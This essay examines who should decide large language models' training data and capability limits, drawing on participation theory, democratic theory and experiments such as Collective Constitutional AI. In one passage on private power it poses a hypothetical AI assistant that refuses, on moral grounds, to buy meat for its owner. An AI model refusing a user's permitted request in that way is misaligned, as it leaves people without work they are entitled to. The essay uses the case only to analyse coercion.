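# Who should set training data and capability limits for large language models: the role of academics, civil society and the public

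## What is decided about a model's data and limits, and who decides it now?

A large language model is a computer program that uses patterns learned from a very large body of writing to generate text and, increasingly, to write code and take actions on a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Two kinds of decision shape a model. Those about data determine what it learns from, and those about limits determine what it may be able to do, or how fast its abilities may grow, before its developer builds it further, uses it or releases it.

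The companies that train the most capable models, called frontier developers, currently make almost all of these decisions themselves. There are few of them, partly because of the cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Academics, civil society organisations and members of the public have asked for a share in the decisions. What that share could mean in practice depends on the decision.

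### How developers make a model, and where they choose

Developers first gather text from websites, books and other large collections, then remove duplicates, harmful material and some private information. The remaining text is the training corpus, and its data mixture is the share that comes from each source, language or subject. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes the corpus for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers teach the model how to behave by giving it examples of good answers, rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, or training it to follow written principles. Finally, they test the model, combine it with other software such as content filters, and release it.

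In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify eight choices in this process on which outsiders could reasonably hold a preference: whether to authorise a use of AI at all, how to collect and curate data, how to label it, which model architecture (internal design) to adopt, which objectives and metrics to train for, how to fine-tune and align the model, whether to deploy it after evaluation, and how to steer it once it is running. They write that a small number of people currently make most of these choices centrally. The list covers machine learning in general, including software that screens job applications, and its first item fits a general-purpose model a little awkwardly because a chatbot has no single use to authorise. Bachmann and colleagues would want a separate authorisation for each application. But in practice a company's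 leadership decides to train the next model, and outsiders usually learn of it from an announcement.

Decisions about training data are made much lower in the company. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who worked on datasets for language models. The everyday tasks of such staff included deciding whether to train a model on a given dataset. All ten said that they judged data by looking over examples in a spreadsheet, and one described reading the first ten and perhaps some from the middle. Those who built the models tended not to look at the training data unless the results surprised them. One engineer said that "random teams" put together parts of the data and that "nobody really reviews it because you can't". Directors and lawyers did get involved with sensitive safety data used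 in post-training. The interviews covered only ten people at one company, before the current generation of models, and automated checks have probably taken over some of the work since. Even so, they suggest that it may be hard to involve outsiders in choosing data, because there may be no single meeting at which the choice is made.

Developers also filter the data. They cannot read billions of documents, so they use software to score them for quality, although *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that "high-quality" has no settled meaning for pretraining data. A common method is to pick a reference corpus that everyone agrees is good, train a small classifier to recognise similar text, and discard documents with low scores. Whoever picks the reference corpus therefore sets the standard for everything else. If it consisted of encyclopaedia articles, a forum discussion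 in dialect could score badly even if it was informative. According to the survey, a reference corpus is unlikely to contain examples of every kind of good text.

Outsiders see very little of this because frontier developers do not normally publish their corpora, filters or data mixtures. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on data policy, lists services such as Have I Been Trained, which people use to find out whether a developer has trained on their work. The existence of these services suggests that companies disclose little about their training data.

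Staff also decide on labelling, architecture and training objectives, though much of the labelling itself is done by paid annotators, often on crowdwork platforms, who follow a scheme that someone else has drawn up. Bachmann and colleagues concede that architecture is too technical for the public to decide directly. People may still care about its consequences, such as energy use, and Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements to justify disregarding public opinion altogether.

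Post-training is more visible to the public. It relies partly on preference data, which records which of several answers a rater liked better, and companies mostly keep this data private. But OpenAI publishes its written principles as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, and staff from functions including research, product, policy and legal approve the final version. The public can read the Model Spec and send comments, some of which have led to changes. OpenAI does not publish the full training recipe that turns the principles into behaviour.

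Developers mostly decide on limits at the end of development, when they test a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and then choose whether to release it, add safeguards or stop. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Bachmann and colleagues would have a wider group agree on metrics and thresholds before development begins, and they add that someone must still judge afterwards whether the system has met them. Today, senior people inside the company make that judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, by its own description. Anthropic also publishes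 its reasons for going ahead with a model, and in some cases needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company can also choose to stop, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to strengthen safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

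The last of the eight points is steering a running system, which includes choosing which outside sources a chatbot may consult when it answers. The developer, or a business that has built a product on the model, makes these decisions too, and users mainly see the answers.

Many employees make the decisions about training data, piecemeal over months and out of public view, while a few executives set capability limits at points that can be named in advance and under published policies. An outside body could therefore more easily be involved in decisions about limits, at least organisationally.

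When outsiders take part in AI projects, they seldom help build the model. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects, mainly public, civic and humanitarian ones, that gave affected people some documented influence. People helped to formulate the problem in 85 of them and took part in governance in 72, but they took part in data collection in only 37, model training in 16 and model development in 9. Mushkani cautions that the catalogue is not a census, since it relies on what projects have put online, and largely on searches in English and German.

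### From being told to having a binding vote

A count of projects does not show how much influence anyone had. The usual starting point for studying that influence is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had seen much participation that changed nothing. At one meeting in New Haven, officials asked a hostile crowd for a show of hands on each part of a funding proposal that residents had not helped write, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

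Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. She calls the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation, because the organisers want to win people over or "cure" them. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. People hear and speak, and under placation they may sit on a committee, but those in power keep the right to decide. Citizens gain real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, and that real programmes might need 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions between them.

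All eight levels have counterparts in AI, though the examples below for the two lowest are invented. The example for informing is a document published in May in which OpenAI (2026) explains how its safety practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The ODI describes the examples used for partnership and citizen control.

| Rung | What outsiders can do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
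| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names | A company appoints a panel to endorse a corpus it has already chosen (invented) |
| 2. Therapy | Have their attitudes corrected | A company answers objections to a model with classes on overcoming fear of AI (invented) |
| 3. Informing | Read | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Anthropic asks about 1,000 Americans which principles a model should follow, then decides how to use the answers |
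| 5. Placation | Advise from a permanent seat | Meta's Oversight Board issues policy opinions that Meta may decline |
| 6. Partnership | Shape the result jointly | Wikipedia's volunteers use a tool called Wikibench to help shape data for the site's own AI models |
| 7. Delegated power | Decide certain matters | Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts |
| 8. Citizen control | Set the terms | Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has written a licence meant to keep authority over data with indigenous people |

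The Oversight Board appears twice because its powers differ by task. The board rules on what people may post on Meta's platforms, and neither task concerns training a language model.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer scale, designed with companies such as these in mind. Its Democracy Levels Framework runs from L0 to L5 and tracks how much of a decision has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process. The paper's example is rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. At L0 the company writes the rules. At L1 a public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. At L2 the process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand. At L3 there is no veto. At L4 the company has also committed in advance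 to start a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model. At L5 the democratic system itself controls when and how such processes happen.

The two scales agree fairly well at the lower levels. Arnstein's first three rungs amount to L0, and consultation and placation to L1. Higher up, Arnstein asks who holds the seats, whereas Ovadya and colleagues ask which steps of the decision the company has given away. Ovadya and colleagues separately rate the quality of the process, including whether participants are informed and whether the result can be put into practice, because a company that binds itself to a badly made decision may do harm. A company can be at different levels for different decisions, such as L3 on its data mixture and L0 on release.

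No company is known to have gone that far. Ovadya and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples for L2, L3 and L5, and their L4 example is the Oversight Board's rulings, which concern posts rather than AI models. The exercises that concerned AI models, including Anthropic's survey of Americans (which the company called Collective Constitutional AI) and Meta's Community Forums, are all at L1. The ODI found that governments, too, usually stay towards the lower end of Arnstein's ladder when they involve the public in policy on data and AI.

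### Who the outsiders are, and whom they can speak for

"Outsiders" covers people with very different claims to taking part in these decisions. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) separate several grounds on which one person may represent others. These include resembling the people represented, having expertise and judgement, and being authorised by those people and accountable to them.

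These can conflict, as a case from American farming shows. In 1862 a magazine asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. The reporters were useful because they were unlike their neighbours. By the 1920s their estimates were proving inaccurate, partly because their neighbours misled them, and the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. It eventually moved to random samples, which were more like farmers in general, but it lost its long relationship with its volunteers.

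Academics bring research methods, technical knowledge and some independence from the company developing the model, and they can explain what the evidence shows. But they don't represent a constituency, and their views on how much risk society should accept carry no more democratic weight than anyone else's.

Civil society organisations, such as digital rights groups or disability charities, know their cause well and have the staff to follow a slow technical process. Bachmann and colleagues suggest them, along with regulators, as intermediaries for a public that mostly lacks the knowledge to take part directly. An organisation's standing to speak for others depends on whether it has members who can object or remove its leaders. Arnstein's warning about "hand-picked" committee members who are not accountable to a constituency applies to any organisation that a company selects.

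Affected communities know things that experts do not. Arnstein describes how planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in how to be consumers. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and both sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Speakers of a smaller language could similarly tell a developer which websites in that language are bad machine translations. Affected communities speak for themselves with more authority than anyone else can, but their members rarely all agree, and somebody has to decide who counts as a member.

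The general public contributes its numbers and its values. No individual can speak for the public, but a sample can because it resembles the public. The weakness of an ordinary survey is that people answer without knowing the options. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked above all for small playgrounds, and doubts that they would have done so had they known that free health insurance was possible. A citizens' assembly is one remedy. Its organisers choose members by lottery so that the group matches the population on stated traits, a method called sortition. The members then hear evidence and deliberate before they recommend or decide anything.

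### Representative of what?

Advocates of public involvement often promise to make AI more "representative". The word can refer to the people consulted, the training data, or the model's answers, and in each case the claim means little until someone names the population and the traits to compare. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a well-known 1929 study whose researchers looked for a city "as representative as possible" of American life, then left its Black residents out of the results.

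Suppose 80 per cent of a country's people speak a language other than English at home. A developer draws a panel of 100 people by lottery to choose the data mixture for a national model, and 80 of them speak that language. The panel learns that most of the available medical and technical writing is in English. Its members want good answers to medical questions, so they vote for a corpus that is 70 per cent English. The corpus therefore does not match the population by language, even though the panel does. If the developer then buys its preference data from raters abroad, the model's answers on religion or family life may match neither the panel's views nor the country's.

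The panel's choice might be sensible, but it would still disadvantage speakers of the majority language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data. A developer could reduce or avoid this problem by raising the majority language's share on its own initiative. The corpus would then match the population more closely, even though nobody outside the company had a say.

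## Why should people outside the company have a say, and why not?

Developers can sometimes improve their training data without consulting anyone, so a better model can't be the only reason to give outsiders a say. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) point out that anyone who defends participation by its results must give it up if another method gets better ones. They prefer to justify it by how people ought to treat one another, and they cite an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer when its rules were explained, but they did when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80 per cent of the groups left the division as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may have just discovered that the division was already good.

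### A say for those affected

The most familiar argument starts from the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Developers' decisions about training data and capability limits affect people outside the company, so by this principle those people should have a say in them. *Democratising AI* (2023) applies much the same reasoning to AI governance.

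The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it has well-known difficulties. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, recount that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but remarked that it seemed to give Latin Americans a vote in US elections. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined several people who all want to marry a woman who loves somebody else. Her choice affects all of them, but that doesn't give them a right to make it for her.

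Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, answers such cases by narrowing the principle to a person's essential interest in developing their abilities and governing their own life. The more a decision affects that interest, the more say the person should have. Nozick's suitors have no claim under this version, because giving them a vote would take away the control that the woman they want to marry has over her own life.

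On Warren's version, people's claims to a say over training data differ from their claims over capability limits. The data mixture matters little to most people and a lot to a few. A pupil in Wales whose school uses a chatbot to help teach in Welsh has far more at stake in the amount of Welsh in the corpus than a pupil in Ohio, so the argument supports giving particular groups a say. The stakes in capability limits are more even, because a model that helped someone release a pathogen could kill people who had never heard of it. Strict limits can also hurt people, such as patients who would have benefited from a medical ability the developer held back. The principle gives both groups a say but does not settle whose interests should prevail.

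Some theorists would give a say only to people who are subject to a decision-maker's laws, which would exclude companies' decisions altogether. Warren thinks this "all-subjected" principle is tidier but ignores important effects that states do not control. Anna Stilz raises a more awkward objection in a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise. She argues that a vote may protect people poorly, since minorities can be outvoted. In a British poll on the mix of training data, for example, English speakers would heavily outnumber Welsh speakers, who might do better with a guaranteed minimum share of the data than with a vote.

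### A claim for those who wrote the corpus

People whose writing forms the corpus have a separate ground for complaint. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, set out the case in steps:

1. AI development depends heavily on the digital commons, meaning the writing, art, software and other work that people have put online.
2. Private companies dominate development, and the people who made the commons have little power over it.
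3. The resulting systems impose costs on the public, such as lost work and a flood of unreliable text.
4. No existing arrangement corrects the imbalance of power.
5. A public trust that controlled access to training data would help to correct it.

They conclude that a country with a large AI industry should set up such a trust to collect the data, license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and attach conditions such as audits. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) also argues that communities should collectively own and manage data because society produces it.

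Contributing training data does not obviously entitle someone to control over the model. A farmer who sells wheat to a bakery has no vote on the recipes. Unlike the farmer, people who wrote forum posts were neither paid nor asked, but this supports a claim to payment, or a right to refuse, more directly than it supports a vote on the data mixture. The philosopher Laura Valentini gives one argument for linking contribution to influence. She had no vote in the Brexit referendum because she was not a citizen, but she argues, in Fung and Gray's summary, that she deserved some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country. Her reasoning would fit Wikipedia's editors, who maintain a resource that developers keep drawing on, better than someone who once posted a restaurant review.

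Chan and colleagues note that one person who threatened to withhold their data would have no bargaining power, because a few documents make no difference to a large model. They therefore want contributors to act together through the trust. They acknowledge that the trust could lose leverage as developers train more on text generated by other models. The contributors' moral claim would weaken somewhat less, because those models learned from human writing.

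It is much harder to argue that contributing data entitles people to a say over capability limits. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* argues that because algorithms turn the public's information into the productive capacity of the future, the public must have a say in its ultimate use. But people who have never been online contributed nothing, and an engineered pandemic would threaten them as much as anyone. A virologist might reasonably ask a developer to leave her papers out of the training data because they could teach a model something dangerous. Her request would carry weight mainly because of her expertise, and only partly because she wrote the papers.

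### Do varied groups notice more?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, believes that wider participation makes decisions better as well as fairer. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she calls for "a wider range of minds to catch what a narrower one would miss". Her earlier book *Democratic Reason* relied partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004.

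In Hong and Page's model, each problem-solver improves a proposed solution until their method gets stuck, and then the next one takes over. Hong and Page assume that nobody always finds the best solution alone, that any solution short of the best can be improved by somebody in the pool, and that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better. Under these assumptions, if the pool and the group are large enough, a random group will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. This is because the best individuals all use the same method and get stuck in the same places.

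The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the result is close to trivial. As the pool grows, the group of best individuals becomes copies of one person. That group has only one method, which sometimes fails, so it must lose to a group whose combined methods never fail. Real experts differ from one another, so the theorem does not show that a random group would beat them. It also does not apply where people disagree about what counts as better.

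Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that real voters rarely judge independently, and that a committee of experts could invoke the theorem just as well.

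Involving people with varied backgrounds probably helps with the training data, where many faults are easy to recognise once somebody has found them. A nurse might notice outdated dosages in a batch of medical pages, and a deaf reader might notice that a filter had removed transcripts of signed interviews. Others could check either finding without putting it to a vote.

The case for giving outsiders a say in capability limits depends on the question. Most people don't know whether a model could help make a virus more infectious, and adding more of them to a vote would not improve the answer. A mixed group of specialists might improve it, because a hospital manager or a former detective could think of a route to harm that biologists had missed. How much risk to accept is partly a question of values, and people may disagree about it even when they share all the facts. The theorems give little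 support for a public say on that question, because they assume that a correct answer exists.

### Private power over others

A company that sets rules for hundreds of millions of people has power over them, and many philosophers think such power needs justification. Steingrüber and Baum examine a version of this argument based on coercion. Its defenders have to show that a company can coerce people through the rules it builds into a model, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that rule by experts could not deal with the problem.

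Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. If an AI assistant refuses on moral grounds to buy meat, its owner can use another assistant or walk to the shop. The refusal coerces people only if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, and a regulator could then remove the coercion by ensuring people had alternatives. A democratic process also needs rules, which some people could reasonably reject. And people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too general to guide a model. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, at least for some uses, with safeguards against monopoly.

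A choice of models protects people who dislike one developer's training data if the alternatives differ. If every leading developer filters similar websites in similar ways, speakers of a small language may have no better model to switch to. Switching gives no protection against lax capability limits, because a hospital that a criminal attacks with the help of one model cannot escape by subscribing to a safer one. The developer has exposed the hospital to a risk without its agreement, and "coercion" is an odd word for that. Wielinga and Buijsman's argument fits better. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they hold that people should take part in determining the conditions under which they act.

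People outside the company can have a say without a vote. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue for "contestability", which requires that people can organise against a company's decisions, that power is divided, and that independent information is available. They worry that a company that runs its own consultation can leave out contentious questions. Contestability suits training data well, because a developer can correct its corpus for the next model. Challenges to capability limits have to come before release if the harm would be irreversible.

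### The need for expertise

Ordinary people know little about machine learning or biology, so perhaps experts should decide. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann made a similar case about government in general, arguing that nobody has time to form a worthwhile opinion on every public question. The philosopher John Dewey replied that citizens did not need to do the research themselves, as long as they could judge how the results bore on their common concerns.

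Dewey's division of labour can in principle apply to capability limits. Suppose specialists estimate that releasing a model would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and would save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, so release would save more lives than it takes on average. A citizen could still oppose release because she thinks society should give special weight to avoiding catastrophes, and expertise in virology would not prove her wrong. But she would depend entirely on the specialists for the estimates, which in reality would be much less certain than these. The expertise objection is therefore strong for the factual part of a decision about limits.

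People outside the company often have the expertise needed to judge training data. An engineer who cannot read Tamil, for example, is a layperson when it comes to judging Tamil websites. But predicting how a change in the data mixture will affect the model takes experiments. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes fields communities could set the values and objectives while specialists handle technical parameters, and the same division seems workable for training data.

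### Who answers for the harm?

Companies can also argue that whoever answers for harm should make the decision. If a model causes a disaster, the developer may face lawsuits and its executives may lose their jobs, whereas the members of a citizens' panel would face neither consequence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) lend this argument some support in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that control requires a person who has something to lose by failing to act, and they want a named individual to be responsible for every consequential decision.

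One possible reply is to give outsiders only the power to stop a release, which would leave the company responsible for every release that went ahead. Rocket launches work in a similar way. Controllers ask each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The drawback is that outsiders who wrongly blocked a useful model would not bear the losses. But the company's own accountability is also limited, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

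For training data, much of the accountability is legal. If a panel insisted on including a collection of books and the authors sued, the company would pay the damages. The company therefore has a fair claim to decide whether it can lawfully use a source, but its liability gives it no special claim to decide how much weight each lawful source should get.

### Elected governments

Elected governments already represent the public and can regulate companies, so giving the public a separate say may be redundant. This is one of five objections to broader participation in AI governance that Himmelreich raises in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022). Another is that participation uses up resources, which leads to injustices. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

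The usual reply is that governments can't regulate AI companies well enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate only within their borders and depend on the same companies for some of their operations. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas say that governments are too slow and that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies to account. But weak regulation could equally be a reason to strengthen regulators, and an assembly convened by a company may have even less power over that company than regulators do.

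Himmelreich's objection is stronger for capability limits than for training data. Governments already license medicines and nuclear plants, and they have courts and access to classified information. But few supporters of democracy would want a minister to decide what share of a model's training data comes from opposition newspapers. Universities, libraries and language communities could advise on such choices with less risk of censorship.

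### Dangerous facts and slow deliberation

If a safety test reveals how a model can help make a weapon, telling a hundred citizens increases the chance that a criminal finds out. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to limit the secrecy this requires. An independent supervisor would read the full record of each decision, and the public would get a summary. Developers could withhold details from the summary for a stated reason and period, but could never hide the existence of the record. The public could then learn that an executive had overridden a warning without learning how to make the weapon. Citizens who set an acceptable level of risk don't need these details either, though they must trust the people who have seen them.

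This objection is weaker for training data, where much of the secrecy probably protects companies from competitors and lawsuits. But the data may contain private information, and a list of the papers that a developer removed as too dangerous would help anyone planning an attack.

Deliberation is also slow, and a new model may be out before it ends. Landemore partly accepts this objection and proposes starting with a quick online consultation through chatbots, with slower deliberation and citizens' assemblies free to revise the results. She recognises that chatbots could distort what people tell them, and cites a comparison of 25 models by *The Economist*, in which the models' answers often expressed more extreme values than those of the average survey respondent across 88 countries.

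People can also deliberate before a decision becomes urgent. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that stock exchanges set the level at which they will halt trading in advance, so nobody has to decide on the rule during a panic. Capability thresholds can also be set in advance, except for dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw. Delay does less harm in decisions about training data, because a recommendation that comes too late for one model can still shape the next.

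### Which public?

Users are the easiest group to reach. Landemore, who would consult people through services like ChatGPT, reports that it passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. But most people do not use ChatGPT, and Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, warns that projects built around users often overlook other people whom a system affects. She also has doubts about random samples of the general public, because they may dilute the concerns of those with most at stake, and would start with the people most likely to be harmed. Those people are hard to identify in advance for a general-purpose model because, as Cohen and Suzor note, the affected public changes as new uses emerge.

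Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because they dealt with each other most often and most deeply, and that the same reasoning now supports giving a vote to people far beyond a country's borders. Fung and Gray cite a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. The climate improves in some countries and worsens in others, whose people have no democratic means of objecting. Stilz warns, however, that outsiders with a vote could override a group that wants to govern itself by its own values.

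Her worry is most relevant to training data, where the public is often a community that does not match the population of any one state. Decisions about Portuguese text concern people in Brazil, Portugal and Angola, while decisions about Māori recordings concern Māori far more than other New Zealanders. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle also excludes people, so those with no stake in the recordings should have no say over them. The principle would exclude hardly anyone from a decision about how far a model may help with biological weapons. Even a carefully chosen assembly of Americans would represent only about 4 per cent of the people at risk.

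## Does consulting a wider public change whose views a model reflects?

To find out whether consultation changes a model, researchers have to compare models that differ only in whom the developer consulted. So far they have done this almost entirely in post-training, by varying the preference data or the written principles. The training corpus stayed the same in these experiments, and the public did not set a capability limit in any of them.

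### Scoring a model's opinions

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) proposes an opinion-matching score for comparing a model's answers with a population's. The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, on subjects ranging from guns to religion. The polls show what share of Americans, and of 60 groups of Americans, chose each answer. The researchers put the same questions to a model and recorded the probability it gave each option, excluding refusals.

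Most of the answers have a natural order, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all". If everybody in a country says "a great deal", a model that picks "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that picks "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work it would take to turn one set of answers into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. For a question with N ordered options,

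score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers average it over all the questions.

Suppose a poll asks whether speed limits should be lower, the same or higher. The public splits 50/30/20, and the model gives the three options 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Matching the model's answers to the public's means moving 30 per cent of the answers two steps, from "higher" to "lower", so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With three options, N − 1 is 2, so the score is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

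That score seems high for a model that has the public's answers backwards. A model that gave all three options equal probability would score 0.85, while one that always chose the public's favourite answer would score only 0.65. The score means little by itself and is mainly useful for comparing models with one another or with groups of people.

Santurkar and colleagues made both comparisons with nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. All 60 groups were closer to overall American opinion than any of the models was. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

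Training on human feedback did not close the gap. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.772 for closeness to the views of very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberals. The later text-davinci-003, which did have it, scored 0.661 and 0.721. It was further from both groups, but it had moved about twice as far from the conservatives. This is partly because it usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, a level of agreement few real groups reach. For example, its answers gave President Biden an approval rating of over 99 per cent.

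All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Almost none of the raters from the period were over 65, according to OpenAI, which suggests that the choice of raters matters. But Santurkar and colleagues could not confirm the link because the company's production data were private. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match a little but left the gaps between groups in place.

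They also warn developers not to train models to maximise the score. A model that perfectly matched a population's views would reproduce its prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on guns.

### Newer models and a narrower menu

Those nine models are obsolete. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested 21 newer ones against the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Most of the team worked at Meta. The polling firm YouGov recruited a representative sample in each country. Each participant read 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers reflected different values. For example, one reply to a grieving person might appeal to their faith, while another might avoid religion.

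The researchers scored the choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to concern with personal autonomy ("self-expression"). In all five countries, people were spread widely over both scales. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and they covered only 41 per cent of the participants' preferences. This figure depends on another language model's sorting of the answers and on a rather crude cut-off, which counts as covered everyone at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

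In a 2023 comparison cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Durmus and colleagues similarly found that models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

This narrowness also limits what consultation can achieve. A model normally writes the answers that raters choose between. If every answer is secular, a religious rater cannot show that she would have preferred something else. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent contained a survival answer. When they asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

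The difference carried over into training. The researchers tried to train models on each of the four kinds of values, using a language model in place of human raters. With the usual sets of answers, the retrained models matched the intended values better than the originals only about half the time, which is what chance would produce. With the more varied sets, they did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Recruiting a representative group of raters is therefore not enough, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. The mothers in Arnstein's account were limited in a similar way, asking for playgrounds because nobody had mentioned health insurance.

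### When the public writes the principles

People who write rules for a model depend less on its answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this in 2023 with 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey company could not track. The organisers also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the screening probably excluded many people.

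Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing principles, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that the training method could not meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity.

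To choose among these, the organisers used group-aware consensus. Software grouped participants who voted similarly, which produced two groups. For each statement, the organisers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the result would be 0.72. A statement that almost no one in one group agreed with would score close to zero, even if everyone in the other group supported it.

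The organisers accepted statements from the highest-scoring down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". There was surprisingly little conflict, with the larger side leading by 75 percentage points on the median statement.

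Anthropic then trained two models using its constitutional AI method. In this method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and AI feedback based on those principles replaces human ratings of harmlessness. One model used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the principles.

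About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The models were equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, while Anthropic's scored 72.4 and 85.2 per cent. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with one of the larger improvements on disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They judged Anthropic's slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

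Huang and colleagues also used the opinion-matching score and found that both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, so the public's principles did not change that. The public's model scored 2 to 3 points out of 100 lower than the other model for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because that model declined to give opinions more often.

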